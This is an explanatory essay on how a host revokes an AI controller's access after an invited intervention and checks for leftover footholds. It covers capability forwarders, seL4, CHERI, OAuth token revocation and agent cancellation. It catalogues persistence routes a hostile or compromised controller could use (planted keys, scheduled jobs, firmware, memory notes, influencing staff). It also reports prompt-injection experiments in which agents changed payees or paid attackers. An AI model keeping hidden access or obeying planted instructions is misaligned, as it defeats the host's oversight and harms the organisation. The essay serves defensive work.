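# Ending an invited intervention: revoking an AI controller's access and verifying what it left behind

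## Invited interventions and what they can leave behind

In an invited intervention, an AI system acts inside someone else's system, organisation or community for a limited time and at that party's request. The host is the party that makes the request and must live with the result. The controller is the AI system, and its grant is the set of permissions it receives for the intervention. A small example is a company giving a coding agent access to its software for an afternoon, and a large one would be a city asking a much more capable system to reorganise its emergency services.

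When the intervention ends, the host has to revoke the grant, which means withdrawing it so that it can cause no further effects. The host also has to find out whether the controller left a foothold, meaning anything in the host that gives the controller continuing access or influence nobody approved. A foothold need not be malicious. It could be a password that the controller created for testing and left in place by mistake.

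### Boundaries and the surgeon

The idea of an AI that intervenes only when invited owes much to a small body of writing on "boundaries", which some of the writers call membranes. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch defines a boundary as the approximate causal separation of regions in physical space or in an abstract space such as cyberspace. His examples include cell membranes, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, firewalls and national borders. For Critch, respecting a boundary means approaching it in ways "gated on the consent" of whoever is on the other side, such as asking before entering a home. One of his norms also covers what enters after consent is given. If a person opens their mind to someone else's influence, the beliefs that go in should be true and helpful.

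davidad, the name under which David Dalrymple writes, is a former programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and took up boundaries as a way to specify safety without first specifying all of human values. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with the writer Chris Lakin, davidad gives the goal as formal injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. An earlier plan of davidad's, which Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), would keep very capable systems in a box. People would take out only plans that solve "bounded tasks for finite time horizons" and that verifiably leave human boundaries intact.

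davidad spelled out what counts as a violation in a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024). A boundary in this sense is a line in a simplified causal model of the world, with the agent's variables on one side and its surroundings on the other. The model lets influence cross only through certain channels, such as the senses. An action pierces the boundary when it makes the model's predictions worse, compared with the best model of the same variables that lets any influence cross. Ordinary speech does not pierce, because the model already expects it. A sound that causes physical damage does. Encasing an occupied house in concrete probably does too, since the model expects people to be able to walk out to the street. Withholding a cure does not, because an omission adds no new influence.

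This definition would count surgery as a violation even in davidad's example from the dialogue, where a patient consents to being cut open so that a surgeon can remove a cancerous tumour. An overzealous AI guardian of boundaries would block the surgeon, and the patient would have no way to stop the AI. Preventing this requires a "boundary protocol", a procedure by which the party inside a boundary opens it for a purpose. davidad credits the idea to Critch and thinks it would be strictly superior to boundaries alone if it worked, but did not see in 2024 how to fill in the mathematics. Allison Duettmann, in *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* (2023), points to protocols that people and computers already use, such as spoken consent and administrator logins, and also leaves their formal treatment as an open question.

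Even a working consent protocol would mostly govern how an intervention begins. A patient's consent to the removal of a tumour cannot show whether a sponge was left inside, so surgical teams count their sponges. Fuller consent at the start would not remove the need for such checks. The philosophy paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* observes that people must understand what they authorise for their consent to be valid, but can never know everything about it. Volunteers in a vaccine trial cannot know everything about the vaccine, because the trial exists to find out. A host that calls in a controller to fix a fault it cannot diagnose is in much the same position. It can approve the purpose beforehand, but it may be able to judge some of the lasting changes only after they are made.

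davidad's definition does suggest what a clean exit would look like, although davidad does not apply it this way. After the visit, the host's behaviour should again be predictable without reference to the controller, except through changes that the host approved.

One commenter on Lakin's post argued that any precise membrane will either leave easy ways to hurt the agent without piercing it, or cover so much that everyday life pierces it constantly. In the second case, the definition would depend entirely on implied consent. This objection is weaker for an invited intervention into a computer system, because the host can state its consent explicitly and list what it approved. It still applies fully to the people who work for the host, because no such list exists for their minds.

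An invited controller's permission lapses unless the host renews it. By contrast, Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) describes a superhuman system with a narrow remit that would keep the peace between states without needing an invitation. It would prevent attempts to shut it down except through procedures fixed at its creation, and retiring it would take a consensus of the world's major powers.

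### An invented example: the water utility

In an invented example, a water utility uses software to schedule its pumps so that the tanks stay full and the pumps draw electricity when it is cheap. The software has started running pumps at the wrong times and the staff cannot find the fault, so the utility brings in an AI controller for six hours to repair it. The utility gives the controller write access to the scheduling code, a login on the server where the code runs, and the right to start cloud jobs, which are programs run on computers rented from an outside provider. The controller needs the cloud jobs to test new schedules against past demand.

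A simpler task would allow a narrower grant. Under the principle of least authority, a helper should get only the rights its task requires. Duettmann gives the example of a customer who risks general theft, rather than one lost parcel, by giving a delivery agent access to the house instead of just handing over the parcel. A narrow grant also leaves less to check afterwards. But repairing scheduling code requires the power to change it, and here the schedule controls real pumps.

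At the end of the six hours the utility needs three things to be true:

- **Authority stops.** The login no longer works, the controller can no longer write to the code or start jobs, and nothing that it set up with those rights can still use them.
- **The host can account for the effects.** The utility knows which jobs are still running, what messages the controller sent and what data it copied. Accounting for an effect does not always mean undoing it, since nobody can recall a copied file.
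- **The remaining state is the one the host wants.** The schedule works, and every lasting difference from before is a sanctioned change, one that the utility asked for or approved knowing what it does.

Any one of these can fail while the others look fine. The utility might close the login on time but miss a cloud job that rewrites the schedule every night. It might have a complete list of what the controller did but find that the new schedule runs a pump dry. Or the schedule might be excellent and the list of jobs empty, while an extra key on the server still lets the controller in.

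The utility also has to end the controller's authority before the final check, because a controller that can still write to a file can alter it after it has been inspected. The check requires a reference state, which is a recorded description of how the utility's systems should look after the visit, and a change manifest, which lists the lasting changes the utility has approved. Restoring last week's backup would remove most footholds on the server, but it would also bring back the fault.

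### Some security terms

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and if the hashing method is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A matching hash therefore shows that the file has not changed since someone recorded its hash, but not that the original file was good.

A *digital signature* is a value that someone computes from a file using a secret key and that anyone can check using the matching public key. It shows that a holder of the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the signer understood it.

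A *credential* is anything a system accepts as proof that a user or program is allowed access, such as a password, a cryptographic key, or a token issued by a server after login. *Firmware* is low-level software built into hardware, and it usually survives reinstalling the operating system. A *backdoor* is a hidden way to bypass the normal checks and gain access or trigger some behaviour.

### Kinds of foothold

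Security teams have long catalogued the ways intruders stay inside a system. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used list of attack techniques, groups these under "persistence", meaning techniques that preserve access through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. When a visitor leaves, many hosts would first think of changing the passwords, but these techniques can preserve access even after that.

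MITRE's catalogue describes the actions of intruders. An invited controller has permission to be on the system, and many of the same actions may be part of its job. The utility's controller might have good reason to add a startup program, which is also a standard way for an intruder to keep access.

| Kind of foothold | What it might be at the utility | Why closing the login leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
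| Credentials | A second key on the server, or a new cloud account | It does not depend on the login that the utility issued |
| Code and firmware | An extra instruction in the scheduling software, or altered firmware in a pump's control unit | It runs with the utility's own permissions |
| Scheduled or delegated work | A nightly cloud job, or a task for another AI agent | The job or agent may hold permissions of its own |
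| Models and memory | A retrained forecast of water demand, or notes that the next AI agent will read | The utility goes on using them |
| Copied secrets | The server's passwords, or a map of the network | The copy is outside the utility |
| People and institutions | An engineer who defers to the controller, or a rule that calls it back for every fault | It needs no login at all |

Credentials are the simplest kind, and are often only a line of text. On many servers, a file lists the public keys whose holders may log in to an account. A controller that adds its own key can still log in after the utility has changed every password. MITRE also lists creating new accounts, adding roles to existing cloud accounts and registering a new device with the system that approves logins as ways to keep access. In industrial plants, the controller may not need to add anything. According to MITRE's catalogue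 for industrial control systems, some devices have default or built-in credentials that their owners cannot easily change and have typically forgotten about. A controller that has learned one of these can use it to log in again, and a search for malicious software would not reveal this.

Changed code can be in the scheduling program, in an ordinary tool on the server, or in the firmware of a device, where plugged-in parts often have their own firmware. MITRE's industrial catalogue also includes infected project files, which engineers use to load programs onto the small computers that run pumps and valves. An engineer who wiped one of those computers and reloaded it from an infected project file would put the changed code back.

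Scheduled work can be set to start on almost any event. The triggers in MITRE's list include the time of day, a user logging in, how long a computer has been running, and a screensaver coming on after a period of inactivity. One technique runs a command when a program receives an interrupt signal, such as when an operator presses Ctrl+C to stop it. So even if a check finds nothing running at the end of the sixth hour, something may still be set to run the following week.

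The usual security tools handle the remaining kinds less well. A retrained forecasting model is a large file of numbers, and reading them doesn't show a person what changed in its behaviour. A stolen password gives access only while the utility's systems accept it, so the remedy is to change the password, because nobody can find every copy. Influence over people is even harder to deal with. In the comment on Lakin's post, davidad called advertising and persuasion a weak point of the boundaries concept, since ordinary advertising already uses accepted channels and is "already pretty bad". One of davidad's suggested remedies was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. The utility would find that hard to adopt, because its engineers need the controller to explain its repair.

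### Careless, compromised and hostile controllers

How hard the host has to look depends on what sort of controller it let in.

A careless controller does its work but leaves things behind, such as a test account, a temporary key, or a job it forgot to stop. It doesn't try to hide them, so ordinary housekeeping works well. The utility can ask for a list of everything the controller created and compare that list, which may have gaps, with the server's own logs and an inventory from before the visit. It can also set every temporary permission to expire automatically.

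A compromised controller would have behaved well if someone else had not been steering it. An attacker may have tampered with the model, stolen its credentials, or planted instructions in a document it read while working. The utility can now put little trust in the controller's own report or anything it signed. It needs records that the controller could not write to and evidence of which system actually connected, and it needs to replace every credential the controller could reach. It should also warn the company that runs the controller, because other hosts may have admitted the same controller.

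A hostile controller tries to keep access or influence, and chooses hiding places with the host's checks in mind. Another commenter on Lakin's post argued that closing every security hole people can find would probably be worthless against a clever AI set on doing harm, because it could think of holes that people cannot. If so, the host should prefer measures that don't depend on finding the foothold, such as wiping the server and rebuilding it from copies that the controller was never able to alter. People still disagree about whether a weaker host can verify anything about a stronger controller.

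Opinions differ on how likely the hostile case is. davidad has grown more hopeful about working with AI systems. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions in davidad's understanding* (2026) reports davidad's view that some of these systems are already aligned enough that their further improvement will more likely than not go well. Even if that is right, a well-meaning controller can still forget a key or read a poisoned document.

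The host will seldom know which sort it has, because a hostile controller has good reason to make its foothold look like a forgotten test account. The utility should therefore choose its checks according to what a foothold could do in each place rather than how much it trusts the controller. It might accept an inventory for a cloud account that holds only old demand data, but require a full rebuild of the server that controls the pumps.

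## Revocable forwarders: granting access that can be withdrawn

The utility can revoke the controller's access cleanly only if it granted that access in a revocable form. Programmers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly in systems built on capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object, such as a file or a running program, and gives permission to use it.

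Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), explain the idea with two ways of copying a file on a Unix computer. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the `cp` program two file names. To open the files, `cp` needs the user's general right to open files, so a faulty or malicious version could open any file the user can open. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the user's shell opens the two files and passes references to them to `cat`. The `cat` program could do its job with those two references and no other rights.

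### Why a bare capability is permanent

In a system with access lists, the owner of a file can withdraw access by removing a name from the file's list. A pure capability system has no such list. A program can use an object if it holds a capability, which is a reference to the object that may have come from the owner or from any other program that had one. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that once a program holds a capability, nobody else can take it away, not even the object's creator.

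Ordinary programming languages have the same difficulty. Rust, for example, has a shared reference type called Arc. According to *safeL4* (2026), which describes a Rust-based operating-system kernel, a program that has shared an Arc cannot revoke it while the recipient keeps a copy.

### Redell's caretaker

In 1974 Redell described a way round this, which Miller and Shapiro present under the name "caretaker". In their example, which uses human names for programs, Alice can use Carol and gives Bob temporary access to it. To do this, Alice creates two small objects, a revocable forwarder that passes requests on to Carol and a revoker. Alice gives Bob the forwarder instead of a reference to Carol, and keeps the revoker. In the water example, Alice is the utility, Bob is the controller, and Carol is the program that stores the pump schedule.

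```
make_forwarder(target):
    forwarder, on any request:
        if target is empty, reject the request
        otherwise pass it to target and return the reply
    revoker, on "revoke":
        set target to empty
    return forwarder, revoker
```

Suppose the controller asks for Tuesday's schedule during the visit. The request goes to the forwarder, which finds the schedule store in `target`, passes the request on and returns the store's reply. At the end of the sixth hour, the utility sends "revoke", and the revoker empties `target`. If the controller then uses the same reference to ask for Wednesday's schedule, the request still reaches the forwarder, but `target` is empty, so the forwarder returns an error.

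The switch also covers anyone the controller shared its access with. Bob can pass only the forwarder to another program, Ted, so a single revocation cuts off both. If a controller handed parts of its work to other AI agents, the utility could still end all their access to the schedule store without knowing who they were.

A forwarder adds a step to every request, and long chains of forwarders could slow a system down. Miller and colleagues reply that KeyKOS and EROS, two operating systems built on capabilities, avoid most of this delay by storing where each chain leads.

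### How a direct reference leaks, and how a membrane stops it

The caretaker has a hole, which Miller and Shapiro mention in a footnote. It works only if Carol never gives out a direct reference to herself. Programs often do this innocently. Many software libraries return the changed object after every change, so that a programmer can write several changes on one line. If the schedule store works this way, the leak takes four steps:

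1. The controller sends the forwarder a request to change a pump's start time.
2. The forwarder passes the request to the schedule store.
3. The store makes the change and replies with a reference to itself.
4. The forwarder returns the reply unaltered, and the controller now has a direct reference to the store.

When the utility later empties `target`, the direct reference goes on working.

A membrane prevents this. It is a forwarder that wraps every reference crossing it, in either direction, in another forwarder. (The word has a much broader meaning in writing on boundaries.) If all the wrappers share one switch, the utility can turn them off together. In step 4, the controller would get a new forwarder to the store, and that forwarder would stop working along with the rest.

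The membrane must also wrap references that the controller passes to the store. The controller might give the store a reference to a notification program of its own, so that the store can report when a change is complete. If the store could call that program directly, it might include a reference to itself in the message, and the controller would again have unsupervised access. Wrapping the notification program routes these messages through the membrane and prevents the store from sending anything more to the controller after revocation.

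Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ* (2011), searched a simplified model of a membrane for cases where an unwrapped message got through, and found none. But they also found that this result does not carry over to TahoeLAFS, a real file system that represents a capability as a random string of characters and cannot tell such a string from ordinary text. Someone who may write to a directory can save the string for write access in a file there. Someone with read-only access to the directory can then open the file, copy the string and use it to write. Passwords have the same weakness. If a reply from the schedule store contained the store's password, a membrane would let it through as text.

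### Permission, authority and audits

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions are the actions it may perform on objects it can reach directly. Its authority is everything it can bring about, including through other programs. If Alice may read a password file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file but not the permission.

Miller and Shapiro use this distinction to answer Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who wrote in 2001 that where capabilities are unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". They reply that this analysis counts only permissions. Bob never had permission to use Carol, so Alice had none to withdraw. He keeps his permission to use the forwarder, but his authority over Carol has ended. Miller and colleagues accept that the claim is partly true, because nobody revokes the capability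 itself. They suspect that comparing capabilities with keys has misled people. A key opens a door but cannot be one, so anyone who thinks in terms of keys will not see how Alice could hand out a forwarder in place of the real object. The reply is good enough for the utility, which cares about what the controller can still do to the schedule.

Auditing is a harder problem because forwarders can hide who has access. In 1984 Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro point out that the list would cover only direct permissions, so it would leave out Bob, who reaches Carol through the forwarder. This can happen without malice or accident, because Alice followed good security practice by giving Bob a forwarder. An audit of the utility's schedule store might list the forwarding program as the only authorised user,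 without showing who can send requests to it. The utility therefore needs a separate register of its forwarders, recording who holds each one, which object it leads to and who can revoke it.

The gap between permission and authority can be large in a group of AI agents. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers, and used capabilities to limit which tools and other agents each one could reach. The email agent could read suppliers' emails but had no access to the bank, while the coordinator could change the bank's list of payees but could not read the emails. Alhindi checked the agents against Meta's rule of thumb that no agent should combine the abilities to read untrusted text, see private data and change things. Each agent met the rule on its own, but the team broke it because the agents send text to one another.

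To test this, Alhindi put an email in the mailbox with a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of them the coordinator changed the account. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and contains no AI model. In 40 more runs the note never reached any agent.

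Alhindi had predicted the failure by tracing every path along which text could travel, without guessing which agents would pass it on. Miller and Shapiro recommend this kind of cautious analysis for any program that might be an adversary. It can either reliably rule out a transfer or show only that one is possible. The caretaker holds a reference to Carol, so the analysis cannot rule out the caretaker handing it to Bob. Alice can rule this out only because she understands the caretaker's code. The utility should therefore supply the forwarder itself, keep the code short enough to read, and run it where the controller cannot change it.

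### A request that gets through after revocation

The pseudocode above works as intended when a computer handles one message at a time. When the parts run at the same time and exchange messages, a request can get through after the utility has revoked access. Stefan and Mitchell found this with Murϕ, a model checker, which is a program that tests whether a rule holds in every state a simplified system can reach. The rule here was that the forwarder must send nothing on after its switch goes off. Murray had earlier found the same flaw with a different tool.

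In their version of the caretaker, the switch is a separate object that the forwarder consults before passing on each request. With the utility's names in place of theirs, the failure runs as follows:

1. The controller sends a request to the forwarder.
2. The forwarder asks the switch whether access is on.
3. The switch answers yes.
4. The utility turns the switch off.
5. The utility receives confirmation that the switch is off.
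6. The forwarder, relying on the answer from step 3, passes the request to the schedule store.

The utility may start its final inspection after step 5, and the late request can then change a schedule that someone has just approved. Stefan and Mitchell reproduced the failure outside the model, using three separate processes written in E, a programming language designed for capabilities.

In the repaired design, the controller's forwarder no longer decides anything and only sends each request to a gate. The gate checks its own switch and passes the request on in one step, so a revocation cannot come in between. Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of this design and found no violation. This is good evidence for the design, though the model had only a few objects, at most four messages in transit at once, and no way to create new objects during a run. A real forwarder could also have bugs that the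 model leaves out.

Even in the repaired design, the gate keeps passing on requests until the revoke message arrives, and an attacker can delay that message by flooding the network or interfering with the computer's scheduling. Stefan and Mitchell suggest combining Alice and the gate into a single object, so that the message doesn't have to travel between them. The utility could get a similar benefit by giving the gate a clock and an expiry time. The gate would then close by itself at the end of the sixth hour, and the utility would need the message only to end the visit early.

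The two published versions also differ in what happens when access is revoked twice. Stefan and Mitchell's revoke message is a toggle, so sending it a second time turns access back on. An operator who thought the first message was lost might resend it and restore access by mistake. Miller and Shapiro's revoker empties `target`, so using it again has no further effect.

Neither version can take back a request that the gate passed on just before it closed. The store may still be processing that request, so the utility should wait for outstanding requests to finish before it inspects anything.

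### Revocation in a kernel and in hardware

Revoking a forwarder makes the old reference useless but does not remove it. Some systems can delete the reference itself. One is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system core) of about 10,000 lines, with machine-checked proofs that its code meets its specification. seL4 keeps all capabilities in memory that no program can access, and records which capabilities were derived from which. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 manual 15.0.0*, its revoke command deletes every capability derived from a chosen one, in every program that holds a copy, and leaves the original in place.

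The command can stop partway in two cases: when it deletes the program carrying out the revocation, or when it deletes the storage holding the capability whose copies it is removing. The manual advises designers to arrange their systems so that neither can happen. For a host, this means the program that ends the visit should not depend on anything the revocation will destroy.

The proofs also rest on assumptions, some of which have turned out to be wrong. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a flaw that let a program with enough rights crash the whole system by using an out-of-date capability to memory. Some verified versions of seL4 had the flaw because the proofs assumed that certain cache operations were handled correctly. For the next release, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting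 a number of the problems they fixed. Even so, few kernels offer close to this level of assurance.

Alhindi's payment team ran on seL4 but did not use seL4's revoke command. Alhindi fixed every capability before start-up, and a supervisor program could stop an agent but could not remove individual permissions. seL4 would allow permissions to change during a run, but then nobody could read the full set in a file beforehand, and any check of the whole team would have to track the changes as they happened.

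CHERI builds capabilities into the processor, where they replace the pointers programs use to find data in memory. Its developers mainly use revocation to stop programs from using memory they have already freed. They face much the same problem as a host whose visitor has copied a reference, because programs can copy capabilities freely and old ones may be anywhere. The current solution, Cornucopia Reloaded, holds freed memory in quarantine until the quarantine reaches a set size, typically a quarter of the program's main memory area. It then runs a sweep that disables every capability pointing to freed memory. Old capabilities still work until the sweep finishes. *PICASSO* (2026) calls sweeping "the most contested aspect of CHERI", and *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) lists the places a sweep has to cover, including the processor's registers and the operating system's own memory.

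Newer designs close this gap by checking each capability when it is used. *CHERI-D* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) stores an identifying number with each object and a copy in each capability, and the processor compares the two on every access. When a program frees the object, its number changes, and all the old capabilities fail at once.

But a version of Stefan and Mitchell's race can recur on a processor with several cores. Each core caches recently used numbers to save time, and may keep accepting a revoked capability because its copy of the number is out of date. *CHERI-D Reincarnate* (Wang, Woodruff and Moore, 2026) makes the cores discard these copies when the original changes. Its design also needs far fewer sweeps. In a test with the SQLite database, Cornucopia Reloaded needed 267 sweeps and the new design needed none.

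*SADRA* (2026) describes another arrangement, for systems in which processors and memory are separate units. The unit that manages the memory first puts up a "fence", which immediately blocks every request that depends on the revoked capability, however many times programs have passed that capability on. The unit then deletes the capabilities. A host without special hardware can follow the same order by blocking access at the resource it wants to protect and then removing what is left.

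### Forwarders at the water utility

The server login is the hardest right in the utility's planned grant to put behind a forwarder. On an ordinary server, a logged-in user can open anything the account can reach, much as `cp` can open any of the user's files. The utility would do better to replace the login with forwarders to the code store, a testing program and a service that starts cloud jobs. It could put all of them behind one membrane, set to expire in six hours, on a machine that the controller cannot log in to. If starting a job returns a reference for managing that job, the membrane wraps the reference too, so the controller loses it when the membrane expires or is revoked. The job itself may keep running with its own token.

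The forwarders could also filter requests, for example by accepting changes to the schedule but rejecting the deletion of old records. Alhindi tested this kind of restriction on a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of cases when it had access to every function, and in 7% when it had access only to the functions its task required. Alhindi also replaced the AI model with a script that made every call the attack needed, which is closer to the case of a hostile controller. The restriction still blocked 73% of the attacks. These figures are a best case, because Alhindi took the list of permitted functions from the benchmark's solutions, and a host seldom knows in advance exactly which functions a repair will need.

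Every attack that succeeded under the restriction used only functions that the task required. In about half of those that fooled the AI model, the agent sent money to the attacker with the payment function, which it needed to pay a bill. The utility has the same problem, because the controller must be able to rewrite the schedule and a forwarder will pass on harmful rewrites as well as good ones.

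Closing the forwarder does not undo such a rewrite. If, in the second hour, the controller added an instruction to drain a tank next month, the scheduling software will still carry it out without sending any request through the closed forwarder. Something similar happened in Alhindi's payment team. The firm lost no money in the test because the agents had approved each invoice before the account changed. But the wrong account stayed on the list of payees, ready for the next payment, and cutting off the coordinator at that point would not have removed it. Revocation also cannot take back anything the controller has already read, such as a map of the utility's network.

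## Ending sessions, tokens and delegated work

Closing the forwarders ends only the access that runs through machines the utility controls. The controller also uses other organisations' services, especially the cloud provider's, and each organisation keeps its own record of what the controller may do. Suppose the visit ends at six in the evening, and at half past five the controller queues a cloud job for two the next morning. The job will test a revised schedule against a year of past demand and save it to the schedule store if it does better. At six the utility closes every forwarder and the controller's program exits, but the job still starts at two.

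### What a session consists of

A session usually means the time between login and logout. For a controller that works across many services, the session has to include everything that lets its work continue without new approval.

| Part of the session | What it is | When it ends if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Login session | A service's record that the controller has signed in | After a time limit or a period of inactivity |
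| Access token | A credential that the controller sends with each request | At its expiry time, often within hours |
| Refresh token | A longer-lived credential that the controller exchanges for new access tokens | Often much later, and sometimes never |
| Cached permission | A service's stored copy of an earlier decision to allow something | When the service next checks |
| Queued job | Work that a provider has accepted but not yet done | After it has run |
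| Timer or trigger | A rule that starts work at a set time or after some event | Often never |
| Sub-agent | Another AI agent that does part of the task | When it finishes, perhaps long after the controller has left |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that sub-agents may have credentials and memories separate from those of the agent that started them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) notes that a long task may outlast its first access token, so the agent needs a way to renew the token. South finds that existing standards work well for agents that stay inside one organisation and finish while their user waits. They may fall short when work crosses between organisations or continues in the background, and the two o'clock job does both.

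### Revoking a token

Many online services issue tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use an account without holding its password. An authorisation server issues the tokens, and a resource server, such as the one that stores the utility's demand data, accepts them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) added a request that makes the authorisation server invalidate a token before it expires. Servers that implement the request must be able to revoke refresh tokens. Support for revoking access tokens is only recommended, and on servers without it, access tokens keep working after the refresh token is revoked.

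The request to revoke a token has to come from the client, the program to which the server issued it. In an invited intervention the client is the controller, so the controller can use this request to give up its own token. The host also needs the separate controls that a service gives to account owners, such as disabling the account, because a careless controller may forget to send the request and a hostile one won't send it.

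The server's reply is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the server returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one that was never valid. Lodderstedt and colleagues chose this because a client could do nothing useful with an error. But anyone who submits the wrong string by mistake will get a success code while the real token keeps working.

How fast a revocation takes effect depends on how the resource server checks tokens. Some access tokens are only reference numbers, which the resource server looks up with the authorisation server each time, so revocation takes effect from the next request. Others are self-contained, so the resource server can check them without contacting the authorisation server. That is faster, but the resource server will accept a revoked token until it expires, unless the server receives a separate notice of the revocation.

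### How long stale access can last

The longest delay is easy to work out for self-contained tokens. Let *L* be the lifetime of an access token, and let *d* be the longest time a revocation takes to reach every server that issues tokens. The utility revokes the controller's refresh token at six o'clock. A server that has not yet received the revocation can issue one more access token, at the latest *d* after six. That token then works for its whole lifetime, so stale access can last for

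*L* + *d*.

Microsoft's Entra service, which manages logins for other organisations, sets *L* to one hour by default. If *d* were five minutes, the controller could keep sending requests until 7:05 pm. An engineer who inspected the schedule at 6:30 pm would have to inspect it again.

Microsoft tried shortening *L* and found that this made its services less reliable without removing the risk. It now uses continuous access evaluation, in which the login service sends an event to the services that accept its tokens when, for example, an administrator disables an account. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a common format for such events, which can reduce the access of "human or robotic users". The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the profile and a framework for delivering the events as final standards in September 2025.

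With events, stale access normally ends much sooner. Microsoft aims for near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Its tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, however, and any shorter lifetime the customer has set does not apply. Microsoft believes this does not weaken security because events now drive revocation, but that is true only while the events arrive. If one is lost, the limit is 28 hours plus *d* instead of one hour plus *d*.

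Disabling an account triggers continuous access evaluation, but removing the account from a group can take up to a day to have an effect. Microsoft does not support continuous access evaluation for guest accounts, so a visiting controller may not be covered. For software identities, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main interface to its cloud data, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*.

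When the ending is planned, the utility can avoid most of this by setting tokens to expire at the same time as the forwarders. A token issued at 5:40 pm would then last twenty minutes, and *L* + *d* would matter only if the visit ended early.

These limits hold only if every server checks expiry times against a correct clock and the controller has no other credential that can get it new tokens. They also apply only to requests that use the controller's tokens. A queued job can get its own new token from the cloud provider when it starts.

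### From receipt to effect

A revocation can also reach the right organisation and still change nothing. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, examine a system in which AI agents reach their tools through eight gateways, each with its own cached permissions. Two receivers collect revocation events, and each forwards them to four of the gateways. Liu, Yu and Zhang divide the path of a revocation into six stages:

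- **C0:** the issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** the sender puts a signed event in a durable queue.
- **C2:** the receiver acknowledges the event.
- **C3:** the receiver checks the event and stores it.
- **C4:** every gateway concerned blocks the permission and returns a receipt.
- **C5:** no effect that the revocation should have prevented takes place through any of these gateways during a set observation window.

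For a delegated permission *e*, the gateways *G(e)* that might accept it, and an observation window *W*, they define completion as

Complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) and, for every gateway *g* in *G(e)*, both C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*).

The middle stages are absent because they record only progress, which is not enough to confirm that a revocation is complete. Suppose two runs have identical records up to C3. In one, all the gateways block the permission. In the other, the link from a receiver to one gateway fails, and a call goes through. A check that uses only the records up to C3 must give the same result for both runs. If it reports completion, it is wrong about the second run. If it does not, it can never confirm a revocation that worked. Confirming completion therefore requires either evidence from the gateways and the tools or a stronger guarantee, such as gateways that refuse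 everything when they lose contact with their receiver.

Liu and colleagues then deliberately broke this link in a test using 16 rented servers and the open-source login system Keycloak. A firewall rule cut one receiver off from its four gateways and left everything else running. The receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation. Of 225 test calls, the 112 that went through its gateways all succeeded, and each created a file or a database row. Once the link was restored, the gateways refused all 225. Thirty repetitions gave the same numbers, as did thirty more on a second set of servers. The team set the share of failures in advance by sending about half the calls through the cut-off gateways, so 112 in 225 does not measure how often revocations fail in practice.

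Another test ran a live agent, using gpt-4.1-mini, on ten tasks from a public benchmark. The revocation came just after the agent's first tool call. When the gateways enforced it, the agent made 31 more calls, all of which failed, and changed nothing. When a receiver had stored the revocation but the gateways did not enforce it, the agent made 344 more calls and caused 145 effects. The agent was weak, passing the benchmark's own check in only 4 of 60 runs. A more capable controller could presumably do more if a revocation went unenforced.

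Sending the event again may not help. Once a receiver acknowledges an event, Keycloak counts it as delivered and will not offer it again, whether the receiver waited for the event or asked for it. Missing gateway receipts should therefore determine when to retry. The IETF's draft standard *Global Token Revocation* (2026), for revoking a user's tokens across applications, does separate accepting a request from completing it. But Liu, Yu and Zhang point out that its optional completion notice covers only the issuer's side.

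They also built a monitor that applies the full definition. Once it detects a forbidden effect, a late receipt cannot clear the violation. In eight test cases, a rule that accepted C3 as completion was wrong seven times, and a rule that accepted C4 was wrong five times. The monitor made no errors, but they had designed it with these cases in mind, so the comparison mainly shows what the simpler rules miss. A positive result covers only the gateways and calls on the monitor's list, up to the end of the window. If the utility stopped monitoring at 8 p.m., the result would not cover anything that happened at 2 a.m.

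### Cancellations and timeouts that come too late

Instead of waiting for the controller's permissions to lapse, the utility could tell the controller's program to stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what such commands do in six open-source frameworks for building AI agents: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests needed no AI model. In each test, a tool wrote a single entry to a log, and Khan checked whether the entry appeared after the framework had reported a stop. Khan uses "cancellation orphan" for an effect that occurs after a reported cancellation and "timeout zombie" for one that occurs after a reported timeout.

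All five Python frameworks produced orphans when the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution used for slow operations. Cancelling stops the code that is waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running. When Khan rewrote the tool in a form that Python can interrupt, it stopped cleanly in all three frameworks he tested this way. The JavaScript version of LangGraph produced an orphan even then, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt such code.

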